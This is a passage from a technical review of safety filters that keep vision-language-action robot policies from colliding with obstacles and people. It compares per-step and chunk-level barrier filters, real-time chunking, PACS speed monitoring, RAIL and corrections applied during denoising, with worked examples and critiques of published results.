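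Even VLPSA, which covers the whole arm, does not eliminate collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons. First, the sensors never detect some obstacles. Second, a held object can slip in the gripper after the grasp, so the protected points no longer match its position. Third, the simulator's collision shapes extend beyond the visible objects. When the arm touches an invisible edge, the contact disturbs the joint velocities that the filter relies on, and the resulting error can push the arm into the visible object as well.

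## Filtering a whole action chunk

A VLA policy outputs a chunk of several commands at once, but the filters in the previous section correct them one at a time. A filter that checks only the next command acts late, even if the chunk was heading for a collision from its first command. After a correction, the rest of the chunk no longer matches the robot's position, because the policy gets no new images until its next call.

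### When a one-step filter first acts

Suppose a chunk contains ten commands of 1 cm each, all pointing straight at an obstacle 5 cm away. Adding up the commands is enough to show that the sixth would push the gripper into the obstacle, but a per-step filter doesn't add them up. With α = 10 and control steps of 50 ms, it lets the gripper use up half of the remaining clearance in each step:

| Command | Clearance before (mm) | Largest move allowed (mm) | Move executed (mm) |
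|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 to 10 | 2.5, falling to 0.3 | 1.25, falling to 0.16 | 2.3 in total |

The filter changes nothing until the fifth command, 200 ms into the chunk, when the gripper is 1 cm from the obstacle. The gripper then slows to a stop after about half of the intended 10 cm. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues more generally that a small action can be safe in itself and still lead to a dead end.

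A filter can use the chunk as a forecast while still filtering one command at a time. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind KNOWS, do this in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their method adds up the chunk's displacements to predict the gripper's path, and checks whether any predicted position falls inside an enlarged ellipsoid around the obstacle. If one does, the method lays out one route to the left and one to the right, each with three waypoints: where the detour begins, where it ends and where the gripper rejoins the planned path. It scores both routes on clearance, progress, length and deviation from the policy's path. It then adds a term to the barrier program that pulls the command towards the next waypoint of the better route, while keeping the safety constraint as strict as before.

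On SafeLIBERO with π0.5, safe success was 49.69% with this method and 47.19% with AEGIS. Park, Hong and colleagues ran only ten episodes per scenario, 320 in total, so the gain is eight episodes and could easily be chance. Results also varied by suite, with collision avoidance rising from 56.25% to 76.25% in the Object suite but safe success falling from 73.75% to 67.50% in the Goal suite.

### Commands that assume a different position

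Agarwal's filter checks each command against the robot's measured state, so its corrections start from the robot's actual position. In his tests, the barrier corrected about a quarter of all control steps, or two to three commands in an average chunk of ten. He notes that the policy doesn't observe these corrections until its next call, which can limit recovery when the robot needs a new plan. After a correction, the effect of the remaining commands in the chunk depends on their format.

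Relative commands, like those in LIBERO, are displacements from the gripper's current position, so a correction early in the chunk shifts every later position. If the tenth command in the example is also meant to close the gripper around a cup, the gripper closes about 5 cm short of the cup after filtering. KNOWS would not prevent this, since it passes the open-or-close command through unchanged.

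Absolute commands set a target position or joint angle, as on Physical Intelligence's mobile robots. The later targets stay where the policy put them, so the error disappears once the robot can reach them. Until then, the gap between robot and target grows. In the example, the tenth target is 5 cm ahead of the stalled gripper instead of the usual 1 cm. If someone removes the obstacle at that moment, the arm may lurch forward unless something limits its speed. Sideways corrections don't last, because every new target lies on the original path and leads the gripper back towards the obstacle.

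*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) describes PACS, a system that converts relative commands into absolute positions before filtering. The policy outputs changes in joint angles, and PACS adds these up from the joint angles measured at the start of each chunk to get a fixed path. PACS then only slows or stops the robot along that path (covered in the next section), so the robot never leaves the path that the later commands assume.

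In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, PACS succeeded in 69% of runs on average when it planned one trajectory through the whole chunk, and in 41% when it handled each action separately. This is good evidence for treating the chunk as a unit, but PACS never steers around obstacles, and the benefit may be smaller for a filter that does.

Another remedy is to call the policy again once the robot has strayed too far from the plan. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) describes one such system, VLA-Corrector, which triggers replanning when observed visual features diverge from predicted ones. The threshold for replanning matters because each call takes 243 ms, which is too slow to repeat after every correction.

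### The chunk-level program in LIBERO-Safety

A filter can also correct the whole chunk before the robot starts executing it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe such a filter in an appendix to *LIBERO-Safety*, their benchmark of robot safety tasks. They argue that VLA models predict commands that belong together, and that correcting each command separately can make the motion jittery.

The filter starts from the current state $z_0$ and uses a model of the robot's motion, $z_{k+1} = f(z_k, u_k)$, to predict the state after each of the $H$ commands. The barrier function is the smallest distance between robot and obstacles minus a safety margin, $h(z) = d(z, \mathcal{O}) - d_{\text{safe}}$. The filter then solves

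$$\min_{u,\,\xi}\; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \|u_k - u_k^{\text{nom}}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{H-1} \|u_k - u_{k-1}\|^2 \;+\; \rho \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \xi_k$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad h(z_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(z_k) - \xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \ge 0, \qquad k = 0, \dots, H-1.$$

The constraint is the discrete barrier condition from the previous section, applied to every predicted state. The first sum is the total change to the chunk, the second penalises abrupt changes between consecutive commands, and the third penalises violations of the constraint. The robot executes the filtered chunk, then the policy produces the next chunk from new images and the filter solves the program again.

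The variables $\xi_k$ work like the penalties in OSCBF. The program always has a solution, but when no safe chunk exists, the filtered chunk can still contain a collision.

The smoothness term penalises differences between commands even when the nominal chunk is safe, so the program changes safe chunks too. For example, with $\lambda = 1$ and no obstacles, it changes a chunk of two commands, 10 mm and then 0, to 6.7 mm and 3.3 mm. The total distance is the same, but the stop is gradual instead of sharp, which could matter when the gripper has to stop just above a cup. Penalising differences between successive corrections instead would avoid this.

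In the example with the obstacle 5 cm ahead, suppose that the obstacle's left edge is 2.5 cm to the left of the gripper's path and its right edge is much further away. (For simplicity, treat the gripper as a point and leave out the safety margin.) A sidestep of 3 cm to the left would clear the edge by 5 mm, and the gripper has five commands in which to make it. The cheapest way to divide 30 mm among five commands, when the cost is the sum of squares, is 6 mm each:

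- Commands 1 to 5 become 10 mm forward and 6 mm to the left.
- Commands 6 to 10 stay as they were and take the gripper past the obstacle.

The squared changes for the detour total $5 \times 6^2 = 180$ mm², compared with 300 mm² for three sidesteps of 10 mm. To stay in front of the obstacle by braking, the program would have to remove at least 50 mm of forward motion from the ten commands, which gives $10 \times 5^2 = 250$ mm² even when spread evenly. The detour also meets the barrier condition with $\gamma = 0.5$ at every step, since the clearances are 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 and then 5 mm. So the chunk-level program steers left from the first command, 200 ms before the per-step filter would act.

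A solver may not find the detour. Each predicted position depends on all the commands before it, and the distance to an obstacle is not a linear function of position. This makes the program harder than the kind AEGIS solves, and a solver that improves the chunk by small changes can get stuck at a poor solution. Using a signed distance, which becomes more negative the deeper a point lies inside the obstacle, helps the solver find the detour. The last three nominal positions lie 3 to 5 cm behind the front face, and if the obstacle is deep enough, their nearest way out is through the left side. The constraints at those positions then push the chunk sideways, whereas the per-step filter only deals with the front face. English and colleagues use such a distance with a general-purpose nonlinear solver to correct chunks between denoising steps.

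Cui and colleagues tested their filter on a real robot running π0. The robot had to put a blue bowl on a white plate, with a fragile bottle in the direct path. Without the filter, the arm knocked the bottle over. With the filter, it went around the bottle and completed the task.

This shows that the method can work on a real arm, but little more. The paper doesn't report the number of trials. If the robot made one run in each condition, and the arm hits the bottle in half of all runs, even a useless filter would produce the same pair of outcomes one time in four. The paper also doesn't report how long the program takes to solve or how the filter obtained the bottle's position. It says that chunk-level filtering greatly reduces oscillating corrections compared with per-step filtering, but gives no measurements for either. The benchmark results in the rest of the paper are for models without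 the filter.

### The price of correcting in advance

A chunk-level filter relies on predictions up to $H$ steps ahead, and the prediction errors add up. An arm that moves 9 mm for every 10 mm commanded is 1 cm behind the prediction after ten such commands. In the example, the 5 mm of clearance beside the obstacle disappears if the arm makes only five sixths of the commanded sidestep. A per-step filter starts again from the measured position every 50 ms, so a steady error doesn't build up.

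Later actions in a longer chunk also become unreliable without new observations, as *When to Switch* (2026) points out. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* adds that in precise tasks every command has to stay within a narrow range, and a longer chunk is less likely to do so throughout. It gives this as the reason developers often let a policy predict a long chunk but execute only the beginning. A chunk-level filter suits this practice because it can use the whole chunk to look ahead, even if the robot discards the later commands.

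Obstacles can also move during a chunk. The hazards in Agarwal's moving-obstacle tests travel at 50 mm/s, fast enough to use up a 5 mm clearance in two control steps and to cover 25 mm in a half-second chunk. A hand moving at 1 m/s covers half a metre in that time. The program of Cui and colleagues allows for a different obstacle position at each step, but they don't explain how to forecast it. Agarwal's tracker updates the obstacle's position every five control steps, so one update arrives in the middle of a ten-command chunk, where a filter that runs only at chunk boundaries can't use it.

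A per-step filter running underneath would recheck each corrected command against the latest measurements, but the two filters can interfere with each other. After four commands of the detour, the gripper is 1 cm from the plane of the front face and still 1 mm short of the obstacle's edge. A per-step filter with a fixed $n$ accounts only for the front face and cuts the fifth command from 10 mm forward to 5 mm. It then makes one more small correction at the corner, and the gripper gets past about 7 mm behind schedule. This is harmless here, but in a tighter space the chunk-level program would need a larger margin than the per-step filter, so that the per-step filter acts only when something unexpected has happened.

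### Real-time chunking

So far the robot has had to wait between chunks while the policy computes the next one. Real-time chunking removes this pause by computing the next chunk while the robot executes the current one. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) presents the method, which works with flow-matching and diffusion policies without retraining the policy.

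If a call takes $d$ control steps, the robot executes $d$ more commands from the old chunk before the new one is ready. Switching over at that point can cause a jolt, for example if the old chunk was passing above an obstacle and the new one goes below it. Real-time chunking therefore fixes the first $d$ commands of the new chunk "to the values that we know will be executed" and lets the policy fill in the rest to fit, much as an image model fills in a missing part of a picture.

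It does this during denoising. At each step, the method estimates the finished chunk, compares it with what is left of the old one, and pushes the new chunk towards the old one with a weight for each command:

$$W_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i < d \\ c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d \le i < H-s \\ 0 & i \ge H-s \end{cases} \qquad c_i = \frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1},$$

where $s$ is the execution horizon and $i$ counts from 0. With $H = 10$ and $d = s = 4$, the weights are 1 for the first four commands, 0.37 and 0.08 for the next two, and 0 for the last four. The intermediate weights discourage the policy from changing its plan right after the fixed part.

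Black, Galliker and Levine added up to 200 ms of delay on real two-armed robots running π0.5, and the method showed no loss of speed or task progress. Related methods also require the next chunk to include commands from the current one. *X-World* (2026) queues upcoming commands and uses those that remain as the start of the next chunk. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for policies that generate tokens one by one.

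All this assumes that the robot will execute the fixed commands as planned, which a safety filter can prevent. The published algorithm takes those commands from the policy's stored chunk and has no input for what the robot actually did. If a filter changes them before they reach the motors, the algorithm still continues from the original commands.

In the ten-command example, suppose the next call starts after the fourth command, with the gripper 10 mm from the obstacle, and takes four steps. The algorithm fixes commands 5 to 8, which together would move the gripper 40 mm forward, but the per-step filter allows only 9.4 mm. The new chunk therefore continues from a position about 30 mm ahead of the gripper, inside the obstacle. The weights on the later commands also pull the new chunk towards the plan that the filter is blocking, when new images might otherwise lead the policy to try another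 way around the obstacle.

Recording the filtered commands would not fully solve the problem, because the algorithm needs the fixed commands when the call starts, and a per-step filter computes each one only at execution. An engineer could instead simulate the filter over the next $d$ steps and fix the predicted results. A chunk-level filter has an advantage because it computes the corrected commands in advance and can pass them on as the fixed part. It is unclear how well a policy would continue from a swerve that its training data doesn't contain.

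No published paper appears to test a collision filter together with real-time chunking, though some use similar methods for other purposes. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses barrier functions to limit the difference between the new chunk and the old one, not to avoid obstacles. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a small learned policy edits commands as they are executed while the large model prepares the next chunk. This resembles filtering, but the edits are meant to improve task performance.

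*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares several other methods for hiding the delay, which would react differently to a filter. VLASH uses the commands already under way to estimate where the robot will be when the new chunk starts, so a filter that alters those commands would make the estimate wrong. A2C2 uses a small extra network to adjust the old commands at every control step, and could respond to a filter's correction within the same chunk if its inputs reflect the robot's new position.

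In the nearest experiment, *AsyncShield* (Yang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned obstacle-avoidance layer on wheeled robots that receive delayed waypoints from a VLA model in the cloud. The robot stores its past positions, looks up where it was when the model's input was recorded, and converts the waypoints to its current position, which accounts for any swerve the avoidance layer has made in the meantime. In simulation with a fast, stable network, the system reached the goal in 80.0% of episodes, against 40.0% for an adapted version of real-time chunking, which steered smoothly into moving obstacles. That version had no avoidance layer, so the result doesn't show how well real-time chunking would work with one. The conversion step would carry over to robot arms. A filter could turn the chunk into fixed gripper positions, based on where the gripper was when the policy received its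 images, then recompute each displacement from the gripper's current position.

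## Slowing down along the planned path

PACS, the system of Römer and colleagues, changes only the robot's speed along its planned path, whereas barrier filters change the path itself. When a person comes close, the arm slows down or stops until the person moves away. The argument for this is that demonstrations almost never show a filter pushing the arm sideways, so a sideways correction can take the policy into an out-of-distribution state, while an arm that waits on its path stays in positions similar to those in the demonstrations. *Intervention-Robust VLA* addresses the same problem by training the policy on more varied demonstrations so that it handles a filter's corrections better.

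### From a chunk to a timed path

The fixed path mentioned in the previous section is a series of waypoints, which PACS gets by adding up the policy's joint-angle changes $\Delta\hat q_k$:

$$\hat q_0 = q(0), \qquad \hat q_{k+1} = \hat q_k + \Delta \hat q_k, \qquad k = 0, \dots, h-1,$$

where $q(0)$ is the measured starting position and $h$ is the execution horizon. On the real robot $h$ was 6 and each command covered 33 ms, so one policy call supplied about 0.2 seconds of motion.

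The waypoints fix the route but not the timing. PACS computes the fastest trajectory that passes through all of them in order without exceeding the limits on joint position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes):

$$\min \; t_h \quad \text{subject to} \quad q(t_k) = \hat q_k \;\text{ for } k = 0, \dots, h, \;\text{ and the joint limits.}$$

This discards the policy's own timing. In a block-sorting task with nobody nearby, it cut the average duration from 25.2 to 21.7 seconds and left the success rate at 93%. An engineer who wants a slower robot can lower the limits.

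Earlier filters of this kind, such as the one in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022), accept one goal position at a time and plan to stop there. Given a chunk of actions, they must stop at every waypoint or skip some. This is probably why handling each action separately did so much worse than planning through the whole chunk in the previous section's comparison.

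### A stop prepared in advance

The safety check comes from Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, whose system is called SARA shield. PACS repeats the following steps up to a thousand times a second:

1. Take the next short piece of the planned trajectory and append a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to rest along the same path.
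2. For each short time interval until the arm is at rest, compute the region that each link of the robot could occupy, allowing for tracking error.
3. For the same intervals, compute the region that each part of the person's body could reach.
4. If the two regions never overlap, execute the short piece and store the braking manoeuvre. If they overlap, follow the last stored manoeuvre instead.

Suppose the gripper moves towards someone's hand at 0.2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². It stops in 0.1 seconds, after travelling 1 cm. SARA shield assumes that people approach at up to 1.6 m/s, so the hand could cover 16 cm while the gripper brakes. A hand-position measurement that is 20 ms old adds another 3 cm. The gripper can therefore keep moving until the hand is about 20 cm away, plus a margin for measurement error. If the gripper moved at 0.4 m/s, the distance would be almost 40 cm. In both cases,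 most of the distance allows for the person's possible movement during the stop.

The arm doesn't have to stop completely every time a check fails. Braking briefly slows it, so its next stop would be shorter and the next check may pass. In effect, the robot slows gradually as someone approaches.

The proof of safety is by induction. The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose it has a stored stopping motion that passed the check. If the next check passes, the robot moves along the next short piece of the path and has a new stopping motion ready at the end of it. If the check fails, the robot follows the stored stopping motion, whose check already covered everything the person could do until the arm is at rest. So the robot never executes a motion that hasn't passed the check, whatever the policy outputs.

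This rests on assumptions about the world outside the policy:

- The error and delay in measuring the person's position stay below known limits.
- Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, a figure that Thumm and colleagues take from a machine-safety standard.
- The arm follows the planned trajectory to within a known error.

The assumption about measurement error looks hardest to meet outside a laboratory. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system in their experiments, though they say laser scanners or depth cameras would also work. The limit on measurement error has to hold for the worst error, not just for a median like the one Agarwal measured. If a camera misses a person, there is no region to check against.

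### No contact while moving, or only gentle contact

A robot that has to take something from a person's hand can't keep 20 cm away from it. PACS therefore supports two constraints. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must be at rest whenever contact is possible. Under power and force limiting, it may keep moving as long as its kinetic energy is too low to hurt:

$$\text{no contact possible} \quad \text{or} \quad T_{\text{robot}} \le T_{\text{safe}}.$$

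Setting $T_{\text{safe}} = 0$ gives the first constraint, so one formula covers both.

The energy limit depends on the body part, the shape of the tool and whether the robot could trap the person against something. For a gripper touching a hand, Römer and colleagues used 0.265 J if the hand can move away and 0.014 J if the robot could clamp it. For a fork near the face, they used 0.001 J, the limit for an eye. If the arm's effective mass at the point of contact is 4 kg (Thumm and colleagues calculated 4.3 kg for a different arm), these energies correspond to speeds of about 36, 8 and 2 cm/s.

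The limits for clamping are much stricter, so it is useful to know when clamping is impossible. SARA shield rules out clamping against the table if the body part can't reach the table, the gap between robot and table is wider than the body part, or every point of the robot link is moving away from the table. It applies similar tests to pairs of robot links.

To measure what this gains, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tabletop tasks and replayed the recordings against a simulated robot on a pick-and-place route. They then compared how much of its route the robot completed under each rule:

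| Rule | Share of the unfiltered route completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Stop at the last possible moment before contact | 59.2% |
| Limit contact energy, always assuming clamping | 82.3% |
| Limit contact energy, with the clamping tests | 92.6% |

The robot was switched off during the recordings, so the people weren't reacting to it. But a trial beside a moving robot gave similar figures, 93.7% for the full method and 55.9% for stopping before contact. Thumm and colleagues also pressed the robot against a force sensor that imitates different body parts. They took five measurements for each of 20 combinations of body part and tool shape, and no peak force exceeded its limit.

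Power and force limiting also assumes that the person does not actively move into a painful contact. If someone swings an arm into the gripper, the robot's energy limit does not account for the energy of the swing. SARA shield mainly limits the first impact. If the robot then keeps pressing on a trapped hand, a separate reaction has to release the hand.

Both constraints come from industrial safety rules. Römer and colleagues cite ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016) published for robots working beside people. That reference is now partly out of date because ISO (2025) incorporated most of the specification's requirements into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications. Each constraint has its own clause in that edition. The annex on separation distances is binding, while the annex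 on contact limits is guidance. ISO still lists the older specification as published and due for revision.

Only a complete application, with its tool, workpiece and surroundings, can be validated as collaborative, so meeting an energy limit does not by itself make a robot compliant. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" for this reason. The standard excludes healthcare, service robots and consumer products, so it does not cover a robot that feeds a patient or a VLA-controlled robot that tidies a kitchen. The same physical limits on contact would still be a sensible starting point for these robots.

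### Why the policy must not observe its own speed

In the demonstrations, an arm halfway to a block is usually moving. If the policy received the arm's velocity as an input, braking to a stop there would create an unfamiliar state, which is the problem PACS is meant to avoid. Römer and colleagues therefore give the policy only camera images and joint angles, so a paused arm looks the same as a moving one in the same position. They note that recent VLA models also commonly leave out velocity.

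The separation isn't perfect. In the PACS simulations, the policy received the positions of the gripper and the objects at the last two time steps, which together indicate velocity. PACS still worked, so a policy can apparently tolerate some information about speed. But slowing down can cause failure in tasks that depend on speed. In air hockey, for example, an arm that keeps to its path but arrives late misses the puck.

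### Success rates with and without the filter

The simulated tests used three robot manipulation tasks from the robomimic benchmarks: lifting a block, moving a can and fitting a square nut over a peg. Römer and colleagues added a ball that moves across the table in fixed patterns and ran 100 trials per task. They tested a diffusion policy trained on 200 demonstrations per task, not a VLA model.

| Condition | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
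|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gripper control, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| PACS trajectories, filter off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| PACS, no contact while moving | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, limited contact energy | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |
| Barrier filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Braking itself had almost no effect on the success rate, which was 69% or 72% with the filter and 70% without it. With 300 trials per condition, a true loss of a few percentage points could still go unnoticed.

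The more noticeable loss, from 91% to 70%, is between the first two rows. This policy outputs gripper motions, but PACS works on joint angles, so the researchers had to convert one into the other. They attribute the drop mainly to small errors in that conversion. However, the direct controller also executed eight commands per call at 50 ms each, while the PACS conditions executed two at 100 ms each, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Whatever the cause, adding PACS to a policy that outputs gripper motions, as π0.5 does on LIBERO, could lower its performance.

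Römer and colleagues describe PACS as up to 68% better than the barrier filter. This is a difference in percentage points. PACS succeeded 72% of the time and the barrier filter 4%, so PACS succeeded 18 times as often. Other researchers developed this barrier filter for robots preparing food, and it failed in 89% of trials even at lifting a block. It is hard to know how much of the gap is due to barrier filters in general and how much to this particular filter being tested with a ball rolling around the table. AEGIS, by contrast, raised task success on SafeLIBERO. The section on the costs of filtering discusses this conflict.

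The real-robot tests are more informative about people. A Franka arm sorted red blocks into a box while a person removed green ones, took blocks from a person's moving hand, and put a fork into a mouth. The sorting task allowed no contact while moving, and the other two limited the contact energy. Each condition had 30 trials:

| Task and policy | Success, filter off | Success, PACS | Time in violation, filter off |
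|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |
| Average | 79% | 80% | 56% |

Trials with PACS had no violations, so every success was a safe success. Without it, every trial included at least one violation, so safe success was 0%. A violation is a moment when the robot could have touched the person while moving too fast, given the assumed limits on human speed, so the unfiltered robot didn't necessarily hit someone in every trial. PACS is designed to meet this same criterion, and its zero violations confirm that the implementation enforces the constraint in real time. The force measurements on SARA shield are better evidence that the constraint prevents injury.

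Only one row of the table covers a VLA model: SmolVLA, a small open model that uses flow matching. It performed poorly at sorting and feeding even before filtering, so the researchers tested it only on the handover. The feeding trials used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and the researchers added a demonstration with a real person.

The barrier filter was also run in the sorting task, where it succeeded in 13 of 30 trials (43%), against 24 of 30 (80%) for PACS. That gap is too large to attribute to chance. Plots of the gripper's path show the barrier filter pushing the arm out of the region covered by the demonstrations, often into places from which the policy didn't recover. When the policy did recover, it usually took a few seconds. A person's hand that comes and goes is close to the ideal obstacle for PACS, because the robot can wait until the hand is gone.

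### Obstacles that don't move away

If a milk carton stands on the planned path, PACS stops the arm in front of it. At the next call, the policy receives almost the same images and joint angles, and if it keeps outputting the same plan, the arm stays stopped. Römer and colleagues say they designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave replanning around fixed ones to future work. A filter like this would probably turn most collisions with SafeLIBERO's stationary obstacles into safe failures.

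People can cause the same deadlock. If someone rests a hand next to the block the robot needs, the separation constraint keeps the robot from reaching it for as long as the hand stays there, while the energy constraint lets the robot continue slowly.

*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system, gives some idea of how often a policy gets out of such a stop by itself. It also keeps a verified stop in reserve, but for fixed obstacles. Its filter computes the volume that the arm would sweep through while executing the next 8 or 16 commands. The robot executes them if that volume is free of obstacles and a planner can find a safe stop from where the arm would finish. Otherwise it follows the previous backup plan, which can leave the policy's path, unlike the braking manoeuvre in PACS.

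In one simulated trial, the arm had to reach a can through a narrow gap. The diffusion policy proposed one unsafe plan after another until it happened to produce one that passed. A policy that starts from random noise can do this, because each call is a new draw. Over the whole pick-and-place experiment, the results depended on the policy:

| Policy | Success | Safe success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
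| Diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 723 |
| Diffusion policy with RAIL | 68% | 68% | 1,385 |
| ACT | 74% | 62% | 1,435 |
| ACT with RAIL | 58% | 58% | 1,294 |

Römer and colleagues cite RAIL as an example of a filter that notably reduces task performance. Plain success did fall for both the diffusion policy and ACT, another policy that outputs action chunks. But some of the unfiltered successes came from pushing other objects aside, and safe success rose by 10 points for the diffusion policy while falling by 4 for ACT. The diffusion policy also needed nearly twice as many steps with the filter, which Jung and colleagues interpret as the policy and the filter working against each other.

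RAIL worked better when the robot executed fewer commands per call. Averaged across eight configurations of each policy, RAIL raised the diffusion policy's safe success by 9.25 points with 8 commands per call and by 2.25 points with 16. For ACT, it raised safe success by 2 points with 8 commands and lowered it by 7.2 points with 16. This is probably because RAIL accepts or rejects the whole block of commands, and a longer block is more likely to contain an unsafe one.

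RAIL would be harder to use with a VLA model. It computes the next plan while the robot executes the current one, so it has to predict what the policy will observe when the current plan ends. This is manageable with the joint angles and object positions used in these experiments, but Jung and colleagues identify camera images and language as a challenge. Each plan also took 0.42 seconds on the real arm, and they assumed that all obstacles stay still. They suggest building the safety constraint into the policy's planning, so that the policy produces safer plans and conflicts less with the filter.

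## Enforcing constraints while the chunk is generated

Jung and colleagues suggest building the safety constraint into the policy's own planning, and a flow-matching policy makes this possible without retraining. A filter can correct the draft chunk between two denoising steps, and the network then continues from the corrected version. If the filter shifts the third command to avoid a bottle, the remaining denoising steps can adjust the later commands to lead back towards the bowl.

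### A barrier check after every denoising step

English and colleagues do this with π0.5. Their method repeats the following steps until the flow time reaches 0:

1. The network takes an ordinary Euler step, which gives a slightly less noisy draft $A$ of the ten commands.
2. The filter adds up the draft's velocities to predict the gripper's position after each command, $p^{(i)} = p^{(0)} + \Delta t \sum_{k=1}^{i} a_k$.
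3. For each predicted position, it computes $B_i$, the distance between gripper and obstacle minus a margin of 1 cm.
4. If $B_i < (1-\gamma) B_{i-1}$ anywhere along the path, it looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to the draft that removes every violation:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad B_i(A+\delta) \ge (1-\gamma)\, B_{i-1}(A+\delta), \qquad i = 1, \dots, H.$$

5. It adds $\delta$ to the draft, and the next Euler step starts from the result.

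The program resembles the chunk-level one in LIBERO-Safety but omits the smoothness term and the penalties for violations. It changes only the three translation values of each command, so the solver has 30 unknowns and ten constraints and takes under a millisecond per solution. The published algorithm has no fallback when the program has no solution.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a single command may use up 90% of the remaining clearance, compared with 50% in AEGIS. The method therefore depends on detecting the obstacle early, and hardly slows the gripper as it gets close to the obstacle.

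The distance formula tends to overstate the clearance. It treats the obstacle as a sphere and measures from the gripper's ellipsoid along the line between the two centres, but the ellipsoid's nearest point usually lies off that line. For a gripper with half-widths of 6 and 12 cm and an obstacle centred 10 cm away along both of those axes, the formula puts the obstacle's centre 66 mm from the gripper's surface, while the true distance is 59 mm. That error uses up most of the 1 cm margin. Overstated clearance may have contributed to the method's worst result against AEGIS, an Object scenario in which the method avoided collisions in 46% of episodes and AEGIS in 78%. English and colleagues also suspect the ellipsoid approximation there.

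### Why an early correction can disappear

After the first of ten denoising steps, the draft chunk is still about 90% noise. If one unit of noise corresponds to a full-scale command of 10 mm, ten random commands typically add up to a drift of about 3 cm along each axis. A filter applied to this draft may correct a collision that the finished chunk would not contain, or miss one that appears in a later denoising step.

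The network can also undo a correction. Suppose only one demonstrated chunk $A$ fits the observation. By the mixing formula used in training, the ideal network output is then

$$v = \epsilon - A = \frac{A^\tau - A}{\tau}.$$

If the filter adds $\delta$ to the draft, this output changes by $\delta/\tau$, and the next Euler step removes $0.1\,\delta/\tau$ of the correction. A correction made at $\tau = 0.9$ shrinks to five ninths of its size by $\tau = 0.5$ and one ninth by $\tau = 0.1$, and the last step removes the rest.

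The outcome is different if the policy has learned more than one plan. When some demonstrations pass a bottle on the left and others on the right, a small push before the draft favours either side can determine which side the finished chunk takes, because later steps reinforce the choice. So an early correction probably has its lasting effect by steering the network towards a safe plan it has already learned. If every learned plan leads to a collision, early corrections achieve little. Real networks only approximate this calculation, and a corrected draft may look unlike anything in the training data.

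A correction made after the last denoising step can't fade, because no step follows it. English and colleagues' algorithm includes such a correction, since it runs the barrier check after each of the ten Euler steps. This final projection is the same kind of operation as filtering a finished chunk. Whenever the solver succeeds, the predicted positions satisfy the constraints, but the network can no longer adapt to the change. English and colleagues did not test the final correction alone, so their results don't show how much the nine earlier ones contribute.

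### The comparison with AEGIS

On SafeLIBERO, the method avoided collisions in 82.81% of episodes and completed the task in 81.62%. English and colleagues compare this with 77.85% and 68.13% for AEGIS:

| Suite | Collision avoidance, English and colleagues | Collision avoidance, AEGIS | Task success, English and colleagues | Task success, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 76.50% | 75.50% | 76.75% | 73.25% |
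| Goal | 88.25% | 81.50% | 87.25% | 75.25% |
| Object | 84.00% | 74.75% | 85.75% | 80.25% |
| Long | 82.50% | 79.63% | 76.75% | 43.75% |
| Average | 82.81% | 77.85% | 81.62% | 68.13% |

The abstract reports relative improvements of 6.3% and 19.8%, which correspond to 5.0 and 13.5 percentage points. The Long suite accounts for more than half of the gain in task success. English and colleagues attribute that result to distribution shift. They argue that in a long task the robot passes the obstacle repeatedly, and each correction by AEGIS moves the policy further from its training data, whereas their own method lets the network absorb the corrections.

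That explanation is plausible, but the two systems ran under different conditions. English and colleagues took the obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find the obstacle in camera images. They say they did this to isolate the control method from perception, but that would require giving AEGIS the same positions. The difference appears to matter, because in Agarwal's tests exact obstacle information lowered the collision rate of his gripper-only filter by about 9 points, more than the 5.0-point improvement here.

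The AEGIS figures also come from Hu and colleagues' tests with a gripper that only translates. When the gripper could also rotate, AEGIS reached 68.9% collision avoidance and 67.5% task success. English and colleagues don't state which setting they used. If their policy could rotate the gripper, their advantage in collision avoidance would be larger in a fair comparison. But rotation could then also explain their result on the Long suite, where allowing rotation raised the unfiltered policy's success from 35.8% to 54.3%.

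English and colleagues report average episode lengths above Hu and colleagues' time limits of 300 and 550 steps in seven of the 32 scenarios (four in Object, one in Goal and two in Long). In one Object scenario, the unfiltered baseline in their table never succeeded and averaged exactly 300 steps, so the 300-step limit evidently applied to the baseline.

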